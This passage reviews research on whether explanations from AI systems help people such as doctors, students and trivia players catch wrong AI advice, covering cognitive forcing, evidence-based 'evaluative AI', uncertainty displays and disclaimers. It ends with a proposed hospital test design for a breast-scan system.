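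Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes of three sizes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI chose the correct one 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the route. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had expected the route to help on medium mazes too.

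Later experiments compared explanations that were easy to check, such as a highlighted line, with ones that took more work, such as a written list of turns ("left, up, right"). The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

This is good evidence that people will check explanations when checking is easy and worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because the maze task was designed to meet every condition. Wrong answers always came with a route through a wall, which anyone can recognise as an error. A heat map may look plausible even when the diagnosis it explains is wrong.

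The account also suggests that people will have less reason to check as systems improve. If each check takes a minute, a person spends five minutes checking for every error she finds when the system is wrong once in five answers, and 100 minutes when it is wrong once in 100. A doctor with sixty scans left would then have reason to check only if checking were very quick or she had a strong reason to fear the rare mistake.

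Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh and colleagues of 24 doctors and pharmacists who worked with cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations that delayed their decisions or seemed redundant or complex, and others read them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study by the same team, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

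### What people need to know already

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked participants to think aloud while using AI predictions in two tasks, to find out what knowledge people draw on when they judge an explanation. They identified three kinds of intuition. A doctor, for example, might have a sense of the likely diagnosis, of which signs matter, and of where AI systems tend to go wrong.

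People saw either feature-based explanations or similar examples. The feature-based explanations did not improve their decisions and made them accept more wrong predictions. The examples helped people outperform both the AI and unaided people. This may be because an example gives a person new evidence about the case. If the system labels a scan "benign" but two of the three most similar scans turned out to be cancer, the doctor has a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on understanding the network. But in the 2024 experiment on explanation style, people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

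People may also know too much to benefit from explanations. In the X-ray experiment reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), marks helped physicians without specialist training in radiology. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the improvement among these 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the marks brought no clear benefit to the 106 radiologists (p = 0.12).

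A reasonable explanation is that the marks made the advice easier to check. An emergency physician may overlook a faint abnormality in a whole X-ray but recognise it once it is marked. A radiologist would probably have found it anyway, so the mark helps less, and a patient might not recognise it even with the mark. However, one p-value just below 0.05 and another somewhat above it do not show that the two groups differed. As the title indicates, the physicians benefited when the advice was correct, so the result is better evidence about accepting good advice than about catching bad advice.

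### Sources, inconsistencies and clues

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which sometimes contain claims that a reader can check without special knowledge. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) listened to people think aloud as they read such answers, then ran an experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. For example, a model might say that one river is longer than another, then give lengths that imply the opposite. A reader who knows nothing about rivers can still notice the contradiction and realize that something is wrong, but she would have no such warning if the explanation were fluent and consistent but wrong.

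Clickable sources worked even better, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. They give readers evidence from outside the model, so readers no longer have to judge an answer by the model's own explanation.

An explanation may discourage people from looking at the evidence behind an AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge factual claims with the help of an AI fact-checker whose evidence they could open. People used the evidence to check the AI in every version of the experiment, but they opened it less often when they also had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Relying on the explanation first saves time if its flaws are easy to see, but a bad explanation that reads well may keep people from opening the evidence that would show it is wrong.

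Experts may also benefit from explanations that point to evidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. A system with 93% confidence used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon. The other, with 87% confidence, correctly answered nitrogen. A player who knew the elements' atomic numbers could have caught the more confident system's error.

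Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways, or may have cited clues mainly on easier questions. When teams revised an answer with the AI's help, they gave an explanation as the reason only 4.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems and 35.0% for their own knowledge.

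Gor and colleagues then compared which features of an explanation predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or closely resembled the question. Only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. Spotting a quotation takes less effort than judging whether an argument holds together, so this may be another case of people avoiding checks that take effort.

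### Puzzles, logic questions and used cars

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that show how much the task matters. In the first, 27 master's students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence at the same stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The explanation therefore made them more confident without making their answers better. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

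In a second experiment, 100 students solved similar puzzles. Neither explanations nor the AI's probabilities for each option helped them significantly more than its answer alone. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes.

The third experiment used logic questions from the law school admission test, and explanations helped a great deal. Cohen and colleagues selected ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly, and divided 80 students into four groups of 20.

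| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which persuasion alone can't account for. They were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Each group had only 20 students, but the accuracy advantage of those who read these explanations over every other group was statistically significant. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

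Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument, while a student reading about a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. That would make checking easier for the logic questions. Bansal and colleagues wrote the expert explanations, which made a good case for each wrong option. The language model generated arguments for its own wrong answers, and these may have had gaps that students could find. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not compare the quality of the arguments. The puzzles and the logic questions also involved different AI models, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

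A larger experiment on used cars found a much smaller benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people who had experience with used cars but were not dealers judged whether a car's price was reasonable. The AI was right 75% of the time. Explanations increased the odds of a correct decision by 16% (odds ratio 1.16).

The researchers used a one-sided test for this result, which can detect only an improvement, and got p = 0.025. They had registered this choice in advance, which makes it legitimate, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00, which means no effect, to 1.33. Of the four predictions they registered, only this one held up.

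The gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better to accept all the advice.

The same experiment shows that people can mistake uninformative evidence for a check on the AI's advice. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The AI was equally accurate whether or not these agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that its advice was right. Yet when the assessments agreed, participants who saw them rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who didn't. Seeing the assessments disagree made almost no difference. People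 may have treated the agreement as independent confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model.

### How often people check

Researchers ask participants in experiments to evaluate answers, but most users receive no such request. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 368,644 cases from ordinary conversations in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without any visible check.

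This figure could underestimate or overestimate how often people check. The records do not show whether users clicked on links or looked something up elsewhere. But asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only sends the question back to the same system. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that received no reply, so they could not count people who read an answer and acted on it. A language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

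Checking also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, more than 70% of those replies contained a check or challenge. These sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). This fits the idea that people check when it takes little effort and matters to them, since someone who runs code usually finds out at once whether it works. But Biswas and Lin did not measure effort or stakes, and the users may have differed in other ways.

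People do not always check an AI system's output, even when the stakes are high. Biswas and Lin mention the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented. The lawyers had a great deal to lose, and looking up the decisions would have shown that they did not exist.

Chatbots often give users little to look up. About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. After allowing for false positives in detecting these appeals, Biswas and Lin estimate that appeals to authority were still 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. When an answer actually came without a source, users who wanted to check it had to find the evidence themselves.

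## Designing explanations for appropriate reliance

People often accept an AI system's answer without checking it, so designers have tried to make interfaces that prompt them to check. An interface can require users to record their own judgment before they see the system's answer, give them evidence without an answer, show them how uncertain the system is, warn them, or slow them down. None of these approaches works reliably. In their review of experiments on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which such changes helped, five in which they did harm, and six in which they had no explicit effect.

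### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A hospital might use a checklist or require doctors to name an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test with AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, answer alone, or wait 30 seconds.

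When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. People in the forcing designs also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the bad advice.

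Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of its gain when the AI was wrong. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing cut the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The two drops are similar enough that this is only weak evidence that forcing helps some people more than others.

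### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. He compares it to an opinionated friend who pauses before giving an opinion, because a doctor still gets one answer and an argument for it.

Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, does not have to recommend anything. It helps users rule out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against any option they want to consider. In his example, a system narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin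 cancer images.

Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with a supporting explanation gives them little help in finding such evidence.

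Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their system calculates a weight of evidence for each feature x of a house and each possible answer h:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A ragged edge would have a positive weight for "malignant" if ragged edges were six times as common in malignant lumps as in benign ones, and a weight of zero if they were equally common in both.

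One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence with the answer hidden, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no answer. The last column below is calculated from the other two. A higher d′ means that people's choices follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | d′ |
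| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 |
| Evidence only, answer hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 |

Hiding the AI's answer made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Showing evidence on every option made them better at judging when to follow the AI, and they took no longer to do the task. Arguments for and against a single answer had a similar but less certain benefit in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues.

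The advantage depends on how often the system is wrong, though. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all three prices reduced people's agreement with the AI by 6.6 points when it was right and by 20.6 points when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, evidence would prevent more correct agreement than mistaken agreement for any AI that was right more than about 76% of the time. People might behave differently with a better system, but we can't conclude from this experiment that a hospital with an accurate system should hide its recommendations.

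Evidence can also be misleading. All the evidence about one expensive house favoured a medium price, and in a smaller follow-up, everyone who saw the evidence on all three options chose medium. A doctor would have the same problem with a cancer that looked benign in every respect the system could measure.

In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some people saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either with or without an explanation. Others could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The groups were about equally accurate, but people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with only the evidence and 28.9 seconds with only the recommendation.

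The recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as c, which here applies to reporting a theme rather than accepting advice. It fell by 0.19 with a recommendation and by 0.34 when the AI also explained it, but exploring evidence alone made no clear difference. They call this a "hidden bias" because measuring accuracy would not reveal it. However, people without AI had a c of about 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to report a theme, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. That shift would be worrying in a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person, but it might be an improvement in a doctor who orders too few biopsies.

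*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. It considers the effort worthwhile in fields such as medicine and law if the user has time to explore the options, though a doctor with sixty scans left to review may not have that time.

### Showing uncertainty and known limits

If a system is wrong more often when it is unsure, showing its uncertainty helps users see which answers to check closely. Evidence that people use it this way is mixed. In a puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, more than twice the share corrected by those who read written explanations. However, the differences between the groups just missed statistical significance, and written explanations did better on the logic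 questions.

Language models can also put uncertainty into words. UC Irvine (2025) reports that when researchers reworded a model's answers to reflect its confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same research found that people had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

A system can display uncertainty about a single word or a whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that this choice significantly affected how people used and verified a language model's answers. The uncertainty display is also output from the system, so people can end up relying on it instead of checking the answer elsewhere.

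Some designers also tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score. The reliability score showed how similar the picture was to the system's training images. One picture had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, so a careful user should have doubted the confident answer.

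Before the task, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the system's answer. They rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but their general trust in the system did not differ after the analysis adjusted for prior differences between people. The particular pictures people saw during the task accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, and the introductions they received beforehand added about 3%.

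People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 pictures, which is not surprising because they were never told which predictions were right. A doctor who hears the laboratory result after each biopsy would have a better chance to learn, although it would be a long time before she heard about any cancers she had missed.

In a field study, *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 delivery and ride-hailing app drivers a tool that suggested when to work and estimated their earnings. Drivers could compare these estimates with what they actually earned. One version of the tool showed a single average for the week, another showed daily averages, a third showed a range from a bad week to a good one, and a fourth added more cautious wording.

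Chen and colleagues expected earnings ranges to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible, but the ranges increased trust. A driver who earns $450 after seeing an estimate of $400 to $700 has less reason to feel misled than one who saw only $550. Cautious wording and more detailed estimates also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when they did not trust it much. Greater reliance may help a company that wants people to use its tool, but it doesn't show that drivers could tell good schedules from bad ones.

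### Disclaimers and highlighted words

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer, which takes almost no effort to add, with two more elaborate designs. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

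A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify the information. A third saw words highlighted if the model had given them a low probability, with red for roughly below 37% and pink for roughly below 61%. The fourth had to work out the answer from an argument that never stated it. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and d′ is again calculated from the other columns.

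| Advice on the logic questions | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Only the disclaimer seemed to help with both right and wrong advice. Highlighting and implicit answers made people resist wrong advice more often, but also seemed to make them adopt right advice less often. None of the designs significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

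The result for the disclaimer is fragile. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people adopted right advice by the rate at which they adopted wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 in one task (p = 0.04), but did not significantly improve it when people estimated the contents of the jars. The increase was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons across the two tasks.

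The same warning followed both right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show people which advice was right. It could help only by prompting them to look more closely. That may help with a logical argument, which a reader can check, but someone estimating the number of jellybeans in a jar still can't see the ones in the middle. A doctor who saw the same warning on every scan would probably stop noticing it, which is the "alarm fatigue" that Bo and colleagues caution against.

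The red and pink highlights reflect word probabilities, which can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. A word in a correct answer can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, and a false answer can consist of very predictable words. Participants did not know that the colours reflected word probabilities. Highlighting also lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. On the logic questions, it made them gain more confidence after poor decisions about the advice than after good ones.

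### Friction and training

Some of the clinicians studied by Naiseh and colleagues skipped the explanations. Designers can add friction, such as a delay or an extra question, to make an explanation harder to skip, but people may then ignore the advice. When Bo and colleagues left out the final step of a calculation about a jar, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also spent much longer on this advice, but the extra time did not improve their judgement.

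Experts may react even more strongly. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists used AI advice less when they had to read the scan first, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Making this doctor commit to an answer before she sees the label could therefore lead her to rely too little on the AI instead of too much.

Training might make such interruptions less necessary. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle study, people did ten puzzles with feedback, then ten without. Every group became better at telling whether a theme was present, and the group that explored evidence without a recommendation improved most. The study had no group without training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. People who saw recommendations also became more willing to say that a theme was present, so training with a system can change how much evidence people require as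 well as how skilled they are.

A short course for Naiseh's clinicians might include cases where the explanation looks convincing but the recommendation is wrong. A course with only successful examples would teach them to find the explanation reassuring.

### Working out how much an explanation could help

Before spending months on an explanation, designers can check whether any explanation could improve the user's decision. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes a way to do this that she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. Designers start by specifying the possible actions, what the user knows, and how good or bad each result would be.

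Suppose the doctor has to decide whether to order biopsies for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer. A needless biopsy costs 1 point and a missed cancer costs 50. If she treated everyone the same, the best rule would be to order a biopsy for all of them, at a cost of 980 points. Hullman and her colleagues define three values, which might work out like this:

| Value of explanation | What it compares | Points saved |
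| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretic | The best single rule for everyone (980 points) and ideal use of every scan (110) | 870 |
| Potential complementary | Ideal use of the doctors' own readings (260) and of those readings plus the scans (110) | 150 |
| Behavioural | Real doctors with the AI's label (300) and with the label plus an explanation (270) | 30 |

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from information about individual patients. The potential complementary value is what the scans could add to the doctors' own judgements. A hospital can estimate both before it builds an explanation, but it needs an experiment to measure the behavioural value. In this example, the explanation saves 30 points, but doctors who use it still lose 160 more than an ideal user would, so the hospital has reason to look for a better explanation or better training.

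Now suppose that all the patients have a lump that feels suspicious, and that even the most reassuring scan leaves a 5% chance of cancer. In this example, a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above about 2%, so every patient should have one. The theoretic value is then zero, and even a perfect explanation of the scan could not improve the decision.

A heat map would give an ideal user no new information, so it can help a real doctor only by drawing her attention to something she overlooked. A display can add information by showing the probability that a label is right. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count showing this probability as explainable AI.

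The calculation depends on an accurate description of the decision, so Benk and Sokol's objection to using decision theory for ill-defined problems applies here too. A reader of Hullman's post gives the example of a loan officer who learns that an AI system rejected an applicant because transgender people have less secure jobs. The officer may approve the loan because the reason seems unfair, which could count as a mistake if decisions are scored on repayment. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover such cases.

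### A design for the doctor's scan

In the breast scan example, the doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, and the hospital can score that decision using the costs above. To find out what information doctors lack, the hospital could then ask several of them to read old scans with known outcomes, first alone and then with the AI's label. Suppose most of the cancers they miss are lumps that have grown since the previous scan, which they rarely have time to open. A heat map of the new scan would not show them that growth.

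A better explanation would place the two scans side by side, outline the lump on each and give both measurements. The doctor could check the measurements with an on-screen ruler and see at once if the system had outlined two different lumps. The screen could also list evidence for and against cancer, as Miller proposes, such as growth for it and a smooth edge against it. If the system can't find the lump on the earlier scan, the screen should show that it found no match, so that the doctor knows to look for herself. Like the clickable sources and visible contradictions that helped readers of language models' answers, these features give the doctor something to inspect.

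The hospital then has to decide when to interrupt her. Recording a first reading might take 20 seconds, which would add 20 minutes to a list of sixty scans, or just over three minutes if the system asked for one on only ten of them. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest using forcing only when it is likely to improve the decision.

A calculation by Cohen and colleagues supports relying on the AI selectively. They replaced students' answers to the visual puzzles with the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far more probable than its second, which would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They did this after the experiment, so we don't know how students would behave under such a rule. The rule also wouldn't prevent confident mistakes by the AI, like the missed abnormality in the X-ray experiment by Rainey and colleagues. The system should therefore prompt the doctor for a first reading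 on scans where the AI is uncertain and on a few, chosen at random, where it is confident.

To test the design, the hospital needs three groups of doctors. One group sees only the label, one sees the label and the side-by-side scans, and one sees the label and a placebo. The placebo is an empty explanation that looks equally professional, such as an outline of the lump with a note that the system has compared it with thousands of others.

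The test should use old scans, so that planted errors can't harm anyone. Where possible, the errors should be ones the system has actually made, shown with its original explanations. If a researcher changes a label from "malignant" to "benign", the explanation will no longer match it, and the error will be unrealistically easy to spot. Errors should also be fairly rare, because when half the advice is wrong, as in some of the experiments above, a doctor who distrusts all of it will appear to have good judgment.

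If errors are rare, the experiment has to be large. The hospital would need about 170 judgements of wrong labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 35%. If one label in ten is wrong, 20 doctors per group would have to read about 85 scans each. The number of scans needed would actually be higher, because judgements by the same doctor tend to be similar.

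The hospital should report how often doctors accepted correct labels and how often they accepted wrong ones, with separate figures for wrong "benign" and wrong "malignant" labels. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, the new screen leads doctors to find one more cancer and order 40 more needless biopsies. If a missed cancer counts as 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, as above, this is a gain of 50 − 40 = 10 points. If it counts as only 30 times as bad, this is a loss of 10 points.

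After three months, the doctor may click past the older scan without looking, or she may have learned which kinds of lump the system confuses. The hospital should therefore repeat the test after some months of normal use. It should also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the software.

### Who benefits from more reliance

The company that sells the system may not want the result of this test. If an empty explanation makes doctors accept more labels, the company's usage and satisfaction figures may improve while the hospital's errors increase. The hospital wants fewer errors without taking too much time. A patient may care most about one kind of error, and a doctor who could face a lawsuit may want a reason she can write down. Designers have to decide whose aim an explanation serves before they can tell whether it works.

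Atf and Lewis describe a distinction Lewis and Marsh use between trust enforcement and trust empowerment, terms they credit to Dwyer. Enforcement tries to make people trust a system by showing them selected information, while empowerment gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide how much to trust it. A vendor who shows a doctor only the system's ten most convincing heat maps is enforcing trust. To empower her, the vendor would also show her heat maps from scans the system got wrong and the system's error rates on patients like hers.

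Empowering users is difficult because someone has to choose which information is relevant. A 200-page validation report gives a doctor all the information, but she has no time to use it. A practical test of the selection is whether her trust would fall if the system became worse, which Jacovi and colleagues require of warranted trust. Ten selected successes would fail this test because they would look much the same for a good system and a bad one.

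People also consider who provides the information. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this rule to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay it by up to a year. Awareness alone may not help much, because a doctor who knows that people rely too heavily on AI may still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong.

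Some developers have published rules for how their models should treat users. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to encourage reliance that goes against a person's real interests, but accepts reliance the person would endorse on reflection.
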